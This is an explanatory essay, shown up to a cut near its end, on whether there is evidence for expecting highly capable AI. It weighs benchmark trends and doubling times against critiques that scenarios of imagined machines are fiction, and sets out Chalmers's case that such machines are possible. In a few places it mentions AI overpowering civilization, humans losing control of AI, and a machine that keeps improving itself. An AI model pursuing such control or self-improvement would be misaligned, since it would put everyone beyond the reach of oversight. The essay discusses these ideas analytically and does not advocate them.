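# Is there a basis for expecting highly capable AI? Extrapolating from evidence versus imagining hypothetical systems

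## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Since Alan Turing wrote about machine intelligence in 1950, computer scientists have argued over whether machines could one day do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. For much of that time the idea attracted little money or prestige. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the researchers who kept it alive through the 1990s, a lean period for artificial intelligence (AI), were taken for cranks. By 2026 the idea was driving trillions of dollars of investment, and heads of AI companies were giving dates for when such machines would arrive.

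No machine can yet do everything people can do, so anyone who expects one is reasoning from something else, such as test scores, the pace of past progress, the fact that human brains can do these things, or just a vivid description of such a machine. These are very different kinds of reasons, and people who argue about AI often shift between them.

The argument often starts when one person describes what a very capable AI could do, such as run a research programme without supervision or write and maintain all of a bank's software. Another answers that no such system exists and that the description is science fiction. The first person may reply with a chart showing a rising line. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania recounts a version in which he and others who regard AI as a normal technology look to market indicators, while his critic points to exponential growth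 in measures of AI capability and infers that very capable systems are close. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in public debate tend to treat human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the large technology companies pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". Fisher and Severini (2025) quote her testimony in *Making AI Inevitable* and conclude that the two sides disagree mainly about how technology develops through history, and much less about the machines themselves.

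### Four kinds of statement

"This model completes these tasks half the time" is a measurement. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents (AI models that carry out multi-step work on a computer) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Supporting such a statement requires showing which tasks the models attempted, who or what judged success, and under what conditions. Each of these can be doubted. The hours are estimates, and the average covers very uneven results. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. Still, these are ordinary doubts, and a second team with access to the same tasks could settle many of them.

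An extrapolation is a prediction that continues the past pattern of a measured quantity, such as "At this rate, next year's models will complete longer tasks." It needs a series of comparable measurements and a reason to think that whatever produced the pattern will continue. The second requirement matters because some patterns cannot continue. OpenAI's success rate, for example, doubled in seven months. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach 92% in May 2027 and 184% seven months later, which is impossible. So anyone who extrapolates a success rate has to use a curve that flattens and decide when the flattening starts. Task length has no such obvious ceiling, but people disagree about its curve too. Fisher and Severini describe a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sees exponential growth in technology as a whole, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who sees the middle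 of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so it may not be possible to tell the two apart from the data so far.

To make a possibility claim is to say that nothing rules out a machine that does all of this. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers from the lean years, makes such a claim when he tells Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". The claim depends less on test scores than on whether anything about computation, physics or intelligence stands in the way. Some philosophers have thought that something does. Fisher and Severini cite John Searle and Colin McGinn for the view that intelligence may be a product of biology alone. Even if Goertzel is right, that doesn't establish when, or whether, anyone will build such a machine.

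Finally, a conditional claim says what would follow if such a machine existed. People support it by reasoning from that assumption to its consequences. For example, if a machine could do any desk job for a tenth of a worker's wage, many employers would probably buy it. Basic economics makes this credible, and people can accept it even if they think the machine will never exist.

A little arithmetic shows how far a good conditional can take a forecast. Let A be "the machine exists by 2035" and B be "it does most desk work by 2040". The probability that both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. Someone who is 90% sure of the conditional but gives A a 1% chance should put the pair at 0.9%. Someone equally sure of the conditional who gives A a 50% chance should put it at 45%. Better arguments for the conditional could raise the 90% to 99%, and the first person's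 figure would hardly move. Nearly all of the difference lies in A, and the conditional gives no help with A. (The next section takes up the complaint that conditionals of this sort are fiction in technical dress.)

In live debate, these kinds of claim are mixed together. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on the AI company Anthropic. METR's researchers judged from scores on well-specified tests that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, and that help from AI models was the main cause. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports two remarks from around that time by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. She said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", superintelligence being AI far beyond human ability. That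 is an extrapolation, and "naively" rightly signals that it depends on the pattern continuing. She also made a conditional claim, that if AI development goes through a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the resulting systems could very easily overpower human civilization. A sceptic of such scenarios objected that METR's report "is missing too much", because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. This objection weakens the measurement of Anthropic's pace and any extrapolation from it, but does not affect the conditional claim. Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

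The four kinds partly depend on one another. A proof that no machine could match human intelligence would refute every extrapolation that ends in such a machine. A long run of measured progress makes the possibility claim easier to believe, since it removes supposed barriers one at a time. But showing that something is possible does little or nothing to show that it will come soon. By Fisher and Severini's account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the dependence explicit in 2009, arguing that a future transformed by superintelligence requires both that current trends in technology continue and that superintelligence is feasible. He thought both were likely but not certain.

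### How capable is "highly capable"?

A forecast of highly capable AI means little until the forecaster sets a threshold. The best-known threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is also the least settled. Fisher and Severini use the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, which leaves open how wide the range must be and whose level counts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that generality and level are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. He thinks AGI arrived with those models, as he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, disagrees, saying that a truly intelligent system should not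 have to take in the entire internet to learn what it knows.

The confusion had practical effects in September 2026, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally agreed. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. That same autumn Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, put AGI at 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In April he had named continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as problems still to solve. All three men had access to much the same public evidence, so much of the gap between "now" and "in two or three years" may come from what they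 meant by AGI.

Some forecasters specify the work a system could do instead of relying on a general term. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research and development from one that can do all digital tasks. He puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Such a threshold is easier to check, although people can still argue over what "fully" requires.

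Transformative AI is a threshold defined by effects on the world rather than by abilities. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016 for AI that sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Readers often took this to mean something like a new wave of gadgets, so Open Philanthropy later published a clarification that charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Open Philanthropy put the chance that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. It did not require the transition to be complete by then, only that AI had made it more or less inevitable, as the steam age may have done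 for industrial society by 1810.

Other writers have used "transformative AI" for smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four published definitions, finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposes three levels instead. Narrowly transformative AI brings practically irreversible change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and so corresponds to Open Philanthropy's term. An AI with effects on the scale of electricity would therefore be transformative under the paper's definition but not under Open Philanthropy's.

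The choice of threshold can reverse the answer to whether there is a basis for expecting highly capable AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of AI surveillance or autonomous weapons could be narrowly transformative with no further technical advance. The case for expecting that level of change depends on politics and deployment, and hardly at all on future machines. They noted that many people thought radical transformation was hundreds or thousands of years away, or impossible.

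### Benchmarks, compute and straight lines

Most of the measurements in this debate come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. ARC-AGI-3, for example, places a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the goal and reach it. Scores on the same test can depend on the software that connects the model to it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when the nonprofit that runs the test used its standard software, and 99.9% through software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the test's makers also cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

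A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Different models qualify over time, so "frontier models improved" compares different models from different dates. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a hundred days.

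Doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If the longest task a model can handle takes a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months, it would reach eight hours after a year.

| Months from start | Task length (hours) | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 24 | 64 | 6 |
| 36 | 512 | 9 |

On an ordinary chart, the first year's gain of seven hours would be nearly invisible beside the third year's gain of 448. On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the height of each point depends on the number of doublings. That number rises by three every year, so the points fall on a straight line. If $H_0$ is the starting length and $d$ the doubling time, the length after time $t$ is $H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives $\log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + t/d$, a line with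 slope $1/d$.

A shorter doubling time makes a steeper line, and small differences in slope lead to large differences in the forecast. With a doubling time of seven months, the one-hour task would grow to about 35 hours in three years, a little under a working week. With a doubling time of four months, it would grow to 512 hours, or nearly thirteen working weeks.

Both slopes are close to published ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task duration, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that this horizon had doubled around every seven months over the previous six years. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months for METR's November 2026 update.

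Steady doubling also weakens objections that sound decisive. If AI models are a hundred times worse at real work than a chart suggests, the gap is only about seven doublings, as Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Growth would close it in nearly four years at the slower pace and two at the faster, but only if ability at real work doubles as quickly as benchmark performance does. Based on records from inside AI companies, Naam thinks ability at real work is growing far more slowly.

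### Where the views part

Some critics hold that even careful reasoning about imagined systems is speculation, and that adding detail to a hypothetical machine does not make it more likely. People who defend the possibility of highly capable AI reply that nothing known rules out machines as capable as people, and that their absence today is not enough reason to dismiss the idea. Forecasters who start from measurements go further and argue that the trends are regular enough to support predictions about the next few years. Naam and others accept the forecasters' charts as records of benchmark performance but deny that this is the evidence needed to forecast highly capable AI.

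A person can hold several of these opinions at once, for example that human-level machines are possible and that METR's chart is a poor guide to when they will come. In practice, people disagree about a few narrower questions: whether gains on benchmarks carry over to ordinary work, where nobody has written the scoring rule in advance; whether the trends will last long enough to reach the threshold in question; how to read the record of earlier AI forecasts; and how much evidence is enough. On the last question, Fisher and Severini find that even people on the same side differ in their tolerance for the risk of being wrong, so that some believers in transformation call it inevitable and others only likely, while some sceptics offer a slower forecast and others think long-range forecasts of technology are not worth making.

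## The case that talk of hypothetical systems is fiction

The objection that talk of imagined machines is fiction predates the current AI boom, and its most careful version concerned nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. In the early 2000s, people promised that nanotechnology would bring mind-reading implants, lives without a natural end and global abundance. Ethicists began to debate who would have a right to such things and what might go wrong with them. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in *If and Then* (2007) that the debate itself gave these promises unearned credibility. His objection applies almost unchanged to arguments about very capable AI.

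### How the "if" goes missing

Nordmann attacked a pattern of argument he called "foreshortening the conditional". A writer starts with a technology that might one day exist and ends with a consequence that calls for action now, and along the way the reader stops treating the technology as a mere possibility. For example, a writer might argue that if brains and machines could communicate directly, machines might read minds, so privacy law needs attention. Another might argue that if machine intelligence gives machines more and more power to act, lawmakers need to rewrite criminal codes to hold machines responsible.

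He accepted that if people ever learned to conquer natural ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objected to shortening this into the claim that anyone who now doubts that research will deliver immortality is complicit in murder. Shortening the claim does not make the research any more likely to succeed.

Nordmann does not object to the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue, though it has the same if-then form. People who heard such warnings asked whether the trend was real and what could stop it, rather than debating the ethics of life under water. Evidence from the past and present bears on both questions.

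Writers can make a prediction seem plausible without evidence by setting it beside wilder ones. Nordmann quotes a Guardian article that predicted a life expectancy of 110 and routine brain implants within thirty years, and described this as the most conservative of a range of scenarios. He notes that the prediction did not come from consulting cognitive scientists or medical researchers. Similarly, a forecast that machines will outthink all of humanity by 2028 can make a forecast that they will do all office work by 2032 sound moderate, though the comparison adds no evidence for either.

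Detail can also make a prediction seem more likely than it is. "An AI runs a research programme by 2035" is at least as probable as "an AI runs a cancer research programme in Boston by 2035", because the second can't be true unless the first is. But the Boston version is easier to picture, and people may take that as a reason to believe it.

Some writers also shift the burden of proof. In a 2006 essay that Nordmann quotes, Nick Bostrom argued that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom added that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could turn out to be false. Nordmann took him to be inferring from this uncertainty that both outcomes are equally likely. This is a little harsh, since Bostrom claimed only that both pictures rest on assumptions, but Nordmann is right that ignorance alone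 doesn't justify a probability. Someone who knows nothing about the matter could divide the future into "human-level AI by 2050" and "no human-level AI by 2050", treat the two as equally likely, and get a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. Dividing it instead into "by 2050", "between 2050 and 2100", "after 2100" and "never" would give 25%, even though the person knows no more about AI than before.

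### Acting on a conditional

"If A, then B" can be true when A is false. Engineers might calculate that if the dam above a town broke, the water would reach the high street in forty minutes. They do this even for dams that they expect to stand for a century, and towns use the figures to plan evacuation routes. Nobody calls these calculations fiction, but on their own they give no reason to evacuate the town today, because they don't show whether the dam is about to break.

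When a decision involves costs, the chance of A can also settle what people should do. Let A be "by 2035 a machine exists that can do most desk work", and let B be "a certain city then loses a large part of its office jobs". Suppose everyone agrees that B has a 50% chance if A happens. The loss would cost the city $100 million, and a $1 million retraining programme today would prevent all of it. For simplicity, suppose the programme is useless if A never happens.

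| Chance of A | Chance of B, given A | Chance of both | Expected saving | Expected saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | $50,000 | −$950,000 |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | $15 million | +$14 million |

The two rows have the same conditional and consequences, but the city should decline the programme if A has a 0.1% chance and buy it if A has a 30% chance.

To decide on the programme, the city only needs to know whether the chance of A is above a threshold. If the programme costs $c$, the loss is $L$ and the chance of B given A is $q$, the programme is worth funding when the chance of A exceeds $c/(qL)$, which is 2% in this example. People who put A at 10% and at 60% disagree a great deal about AI, but they should vote the same way on the programme. If the estimates were 0.1% and 5%, people would have to settle their disagreement first, because the threshold lies between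 them. A rough range may be enough, so the demand for an estimate of A is often easier to meet than it sounds.

This reasoning becomes unreliable when the imagined loss is enormous. If the loss were $100 trillion instead of $100 million, the programme would be worth funding once the chance of A passed one in fifty million. Nobody can tell whether an unprecedented event is more or less likely than that, so almost any story would justify the spending if its consequences were terrible enough. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski called it a parlor trick to multiply astronomical numbers by tiny probabilities until you feel obliged to do something strange.

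A defender of speculation can answer that ordinary prudence works the same way. People insure houses they never expect to burn, and it makes sense to prepare for an unlikely outcome if it would be severe enough. This is a good answer, but the comparison holds only where there is some reason, apart from the size of the loss, to put A above a rough minimum. Insurers have such a reason because they have records of fires.

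A severe consequence is a good reason to find out more about A, and Nordmann seems to have accepted this. According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, an account of a meeting he attended, he recommended that a committee of historians and statisticians critically assess Ray Kurzweil's thesis of exponential growth. He also wanted a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing (building things with molecule-sized machines) was possible, and scientists to distinguish publicly between what is physically possible and what is technically feasible. Each of these would help to estimate an A.

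### Where an estimate could come from

In 1945, as physicists prepared to test the first atomic bomb, someone asked whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and if each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction would spread. Physicists at Los Alamos analyzed the problem and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski opens his Idle Words talk with this story and says they were confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. So careful people can reason about a device that does not yet exist and an event without precedent if they have a good theory.

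*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, examines the percentages people quote for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence. They thought a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic.

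A forecaster can reason from a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, as an insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers. There is never one correct reference class, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction through AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed large numbers of people as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control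 of it.

A forecaster can also reason from a theory, as the Los Alamos physicists did. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, several forecasters have assumed that a general AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and have then made further assumptions about how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor find this far more tenuous than the asteroid case, though it is at least an attempt to estimate A.

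The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting tried to persuade one another about such risks. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%. The median skilled forecaster put it at 0.38%. Few people changed their minds. According to the AI as Normal Technology essay, the forecasters' reasons were much the same speculation that anyone engages in when talking about superintelligent AI.

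Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that past forecasts can't show whom to trust about very rare events. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, while G never goes below 1% and so overstates the probability of anything rarer, sometimes by a factor of thousands. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, you would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that F would score better under the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under the Brier rule, which uses the squared error, you would need around a trillion. The numbers are this large because only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%, and G loses very little on those.

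These figures assume that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck affects both alike and the comparison is much more precise. With a floor of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, F's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is about $\varepsilon^2/4$ per forecast, with a standard deviation of about $\varepsilon/2$. The comparison then needs about $(1.645 \times 2/\varepsilon)^2$ forecasts, or roughly a hundred thousand. That is a thousand times fewer, but still far too many for a forecaster of catastrophes.

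This argument has much less force against forecasts of capability. Someone who gives a 30% chance that a machine will be able to do most desk work by 2035 is not forecasting a tail event. Shorter-term forecasts about what next year's models will do can be checked regularly, and a person who is usually wrong about them will have a visibly poor record fairly soon.

Forecasters also have replies about the harder cases. People who refuse to give numbers still make claims about the future, using words such as "negligible" or "unlikely" that readers interpret very differently. A reader commenting under the AI as Normal Technology essay pointed out that uncertainty can support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction is itself a claim about probabilities. A number also lets other people see how someone responds to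 news. Although there was no agreed reference class for the war in Ukraine, the combined estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus that Russia would invade before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion.

The Ukraine example shows that judgment can be useful without a clean reference class. But that question was settled within weeks, and a single success can't show that the same people can foresee a one-time event decades from now. The example supports forecasts of AI capability over the next year or two much better than it supports forecasts of extinction.

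Narayanan and Kapoor concede most of this. They write in "AI as Normal Technology" that their objection is empirical rather than one of principle, and that it concerns policy. They think governments must justify restricting the public's freedom, which is a higher standard than forming an expectation requires. They also think people can forecast AI milestones, and that success at this is evidence of skill. They even agreed with a Metaculus estimate of 96% for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but didn't think it meant much because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think such exams have very little construct validity, meaning that they measure very little of the ability people take them to measure. So their objection to forecasts of capability, unlike their objection to forecasts of extinction, is that the evidence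 is of the wrong kind.

### Claims that nothing could refute

Cegłowski's Idle Words talk criticizes the content of the stories. He reduces Bostrom's book on superintelligence to six premises: minds exist; brains are ordinary matter; many other kinds of mind are possible, some of them smarter than ours; computers can still become much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and it would want to improve itself and could do so repeatedly. He finds the early premises easy to accept and directs most of his criticism at the later ones.

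A reader can find each of the six premises plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because the argument needs all of them to be true. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 53%. At 70% each, it is about 12%.

The same arithmetic limits what Idle Words can establish about capable AI in general, because it gives only the chance of one route to one outcome, a sudden runaway to superintelligence. A machine could do most desk work without any desire to improve itself, since engineers could improve it. Someone who rejects Cegłowski's sixth premise therefore rejects the runaway but can still accept much of the rest of the case for capable AI.

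Cegłowski shows how easy such stories are to invent by telling one about a team that builds a robot to tell jokes. The robot is barely funny at first, but it helps with its own redesign, and over one weekend it improves itself so many times that everyone who hears it on Monday dies laughing. Eventually the whole human species does too. Each step follows from the last about as well as in the serious versions. The parody is a good objection to people whose only support for superintelligence is a coherent story, but it doesn't answer anyone who has separate evidence for the steps.

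He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it is fun to think about but completely inaccessible to experiment, "given our current technology". In 2016 AI succeeded by pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, and he saw no part of them that a machine could repeatedly adjust to make itself better, short of retraining on more data. By 2026 OpenAI was publishing the share of research tasks that its agents complete, and METR had estimated how much faster AI development was going at Anthropic. People rightly dispute those figures, but some questions about AI risk can now be tested. Experiments still cannot show how a mind far beyond any human one would behave.

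A forecast's wording also affects whether an observation could refute it. No observation could refute "AI will eventually surpass us", because there is always more time, but "By the end of 2027 agents will complete four out of five tasks that take a researcher two to four hours" could be shown false at the end of 2027. People who expect highly capable AI make both sorts of claim, and the objection that their claims are untestable applies only to those without a date or without a measure.

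Cegłowski recommends a different check, which he calls the outside view, for people who can't assess the arguments themselves. If people in funny robes came to your door with an irrefutable case that a UFO would arrive in two years, you would still conclude from the robes, the remote compound and the speaking in unison that they were a cult. From the outside, he thinks, belief in superintelligence looks like a religion for programmers, with a god that they build themselves. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended his talk ten years later.

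The outside view is a reasonable tool, since a wrong argument can be hard to refute. But it needs a reference class. Cegłowski compares believers in superintelligence to a UFO cult, though the Los Alamos physicists in his own opening story also took seriously a possibility that sounded insane to outsiders. The choice of comparison largely determines the conclusion, and the outside view provides no way to make that choice. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with these scenarios, treats whether the core idea is right separately from the talk's broader implications. That seems the right approach. The believers' behavior is a reason to check their arguments more carefully, but it matters less when the arguments are easier to check.

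### What attention costs

Even a true claim about what a likely machine would do could take up time that people should spend on something else. Nordmann thought that ethical concern was scarce and that his colleagues were wasting it on machines that would read thoughts. He thought they should attend to deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using. Its implanted electrodes relieve tremors and severe depression and can also alter a patient's mood. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, added that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it, since debating a technology's consequences makes claims about its power more credible. Cegłowski made much the same complaint about misplaced attention in AI in his Idle Words talk, saying it was as if the bomb's designers had thought only about setting fire to the atmosphere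 and forgotten that they were also making nuclear weapons.

Promoters of speculation replied that thinking early is a small burden compared with being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores what else the same people could have done with their time. They have a point, but the value of attention depends on how much is at stake and how much an early start would help, as well as on how certain the technology is. Ethicists who wait until a technology is certain may find that nobody can change it any more. Similarly, in the comments under Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, someone who comments on AI safety agreed that superintelligence was not imminent and that the current kind of language model would not lead to it, but denied that this was a reason to stop talking about it.

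Part of the disagreement is about what scenarios are for. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) grants that Nordmann's criticisms apply to people who treat scenarios as knowledge of what is coming. Others use scenarios to bring out assumptions or compare possible futures, and they don't need to estimate how likely a scenario is because they aren't claiming it will happen. Nordmann was happy for philosophers to test ideas with outlandish cases, provided they don't come to believe them. The difficulty comes when someone moves from a thought experiment to a recommendation. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School suggests that the more someone has to speculate about a technology's features, the more theoretical the inquiry should stay. By this rule, a philosopher could imagine a perfectly obedient superintelligence to learn about obedience, but should not use it to draft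 legislation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing whether dramatic talk about the future drives out concern for the present. More than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom took part, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants who had read dramatic warnings about AI were still highly concerned about its present problems. This is decent evidence against the simple version of the charge, that readers can worry about only one thing. It is weaker evidence about Nordmann's and Cegłowski's versions, which concern how ethicists spend their careers and what an industry chooses to work on, because a survey of the public can't measure either.

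### What measured trends change

Nordmann had already met people who, unlike the Guardian's readers, argued from data. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers, these links could process only 2 bits a minute in 2002 but 40 about four years later, a doubling time of roughly eleven months. The minutes added that, at a similar rate of progress, the links might match the speed of natural speech by 2020.

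He was unimpressed for two reasons. He thought the confidence in the minutes came from Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips. Moore's law held partly because the chip industry used it as a plan, and there was no such plan for brain implants. He also thought the chart measured the wrong thing. Patients were picking out letters on a screen by concentrating. He accepted the measurements but denied that getting faster at this would ever lead to the communication of thoughts.

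A chart alone does not answer Nordmann, but it changes the argument. Without any relevant measurements, nobody has a basis for putting the probability of A at 30% rather than 0.1%, and the charge of fiction is close to decisive. With a series of measurements, the sceptic has to argue that the trend will stop or that it doesn't lead to A. Nordmann conceded that some extrapolations are reasonable, giving global warming as his example. Nobody had to assume an entirely new capability or a dramatic breakthrough to believe in that trend. Forecasters of AI therefore have to show that their extrapolation is more like the one for global warming than the one for brain implants.

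Forecasts based on trend data can also be tested, at least over short periods, contrary to the charge that nothing could refute them. If models can complete one-hour tasks today, a doubling time of four months implies eight-hour tasks in a year, while one of seven months implies tasks of a little over three hours. Measuring again in a year would distinguish the two forecasts, and if models were still limited to one-hour tasks, both would have failed.

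The objection that hypothetical systems take attention from present harms would apply however good the data were. A higher chance of A makes hypothetical systems more worth thinking about, but present harms could still come first if work on them does more good. Better data on what AI can do also wouldn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction estimates, because it doesn't measure how often people lose control of AI. The charge of fiction still applies almost fully to claims about machines that are not on any measured scale, such as a mind that outthinks humanity as a whole. A forecaster could extend the trend in task length for decades and would still need a separate argument that doing long enough tasks amounts to outthinking humanity.

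## The case from principle: why capable machines are thought possible

Some people expect very capable machines because human brains already do most of what people hope or fear a machine might do. A brain is a physical object that evolution produced without a plan, so it is hard to see why engineers, who can plan, could never make something comparable. This argument doesn't depend on measurements of AI progress, so disappointing test scores don't weaken it, but it also can't be used to predict when such machines would be built.

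In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers lays out the argument premise by premise, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He gives two routes to a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.

### Brains and evolution

One route is to copy the brain. Chalmers's emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
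2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system, such as a heart, whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior, and "before long" means within centuries. The conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", which are things that stop people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. Someone who accepts all three premises therefore agrees only that human-level machines will exist at some point in the next few centuries if nothing prevents it.

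Some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that a perfect copy of the brain's behavior might still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by judging intelligence wholly by behavior. A working drug designed by a machine will cure people whether or not the machine understood anything. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm can copy, and Chalmers answers that engineers might build a machine that uses the same processes. This is a fair reply, but if Penrose is right, human-level machines would be possible only on computers unlike those AI companies now use.

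The argument for capable machines would face a more serious problem if something non-physical helped control the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he finds little evidence that it affects behavior in a way nobody could emulate, though he doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

The other argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Chalmers argues that if evolution could do this, people should in principle be able to do it much faster. An opponent can reply that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. Its success on Earth is little evidence against this, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. If that happened on only one suitable planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would look back on the same kind of history as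 ours. The objection weakens the inference that intelligent machines should be fairly easy to make, but it doesn't affect whether they are possible.

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He didn't trust forecasts that extrapolated the speed of computers, because he thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

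### From human level to beyond it

Chalmers's next step depends on how people make the first human-level machine. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children is a method of making human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Similarly, emulating a brain more accurately only gives a closer copy of the same brain. A learning algorithm is extendible, since engineers can improve it or train it for longer. Chalmers thinks that if human-level AI is possible, some extendible method can probably produce it, and that a machine more intelligent than any person should then follow within decades.

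To get from there to superintelligence, Chalmers uses an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at intellectual work could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Chalmers notes that this chain relies on an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

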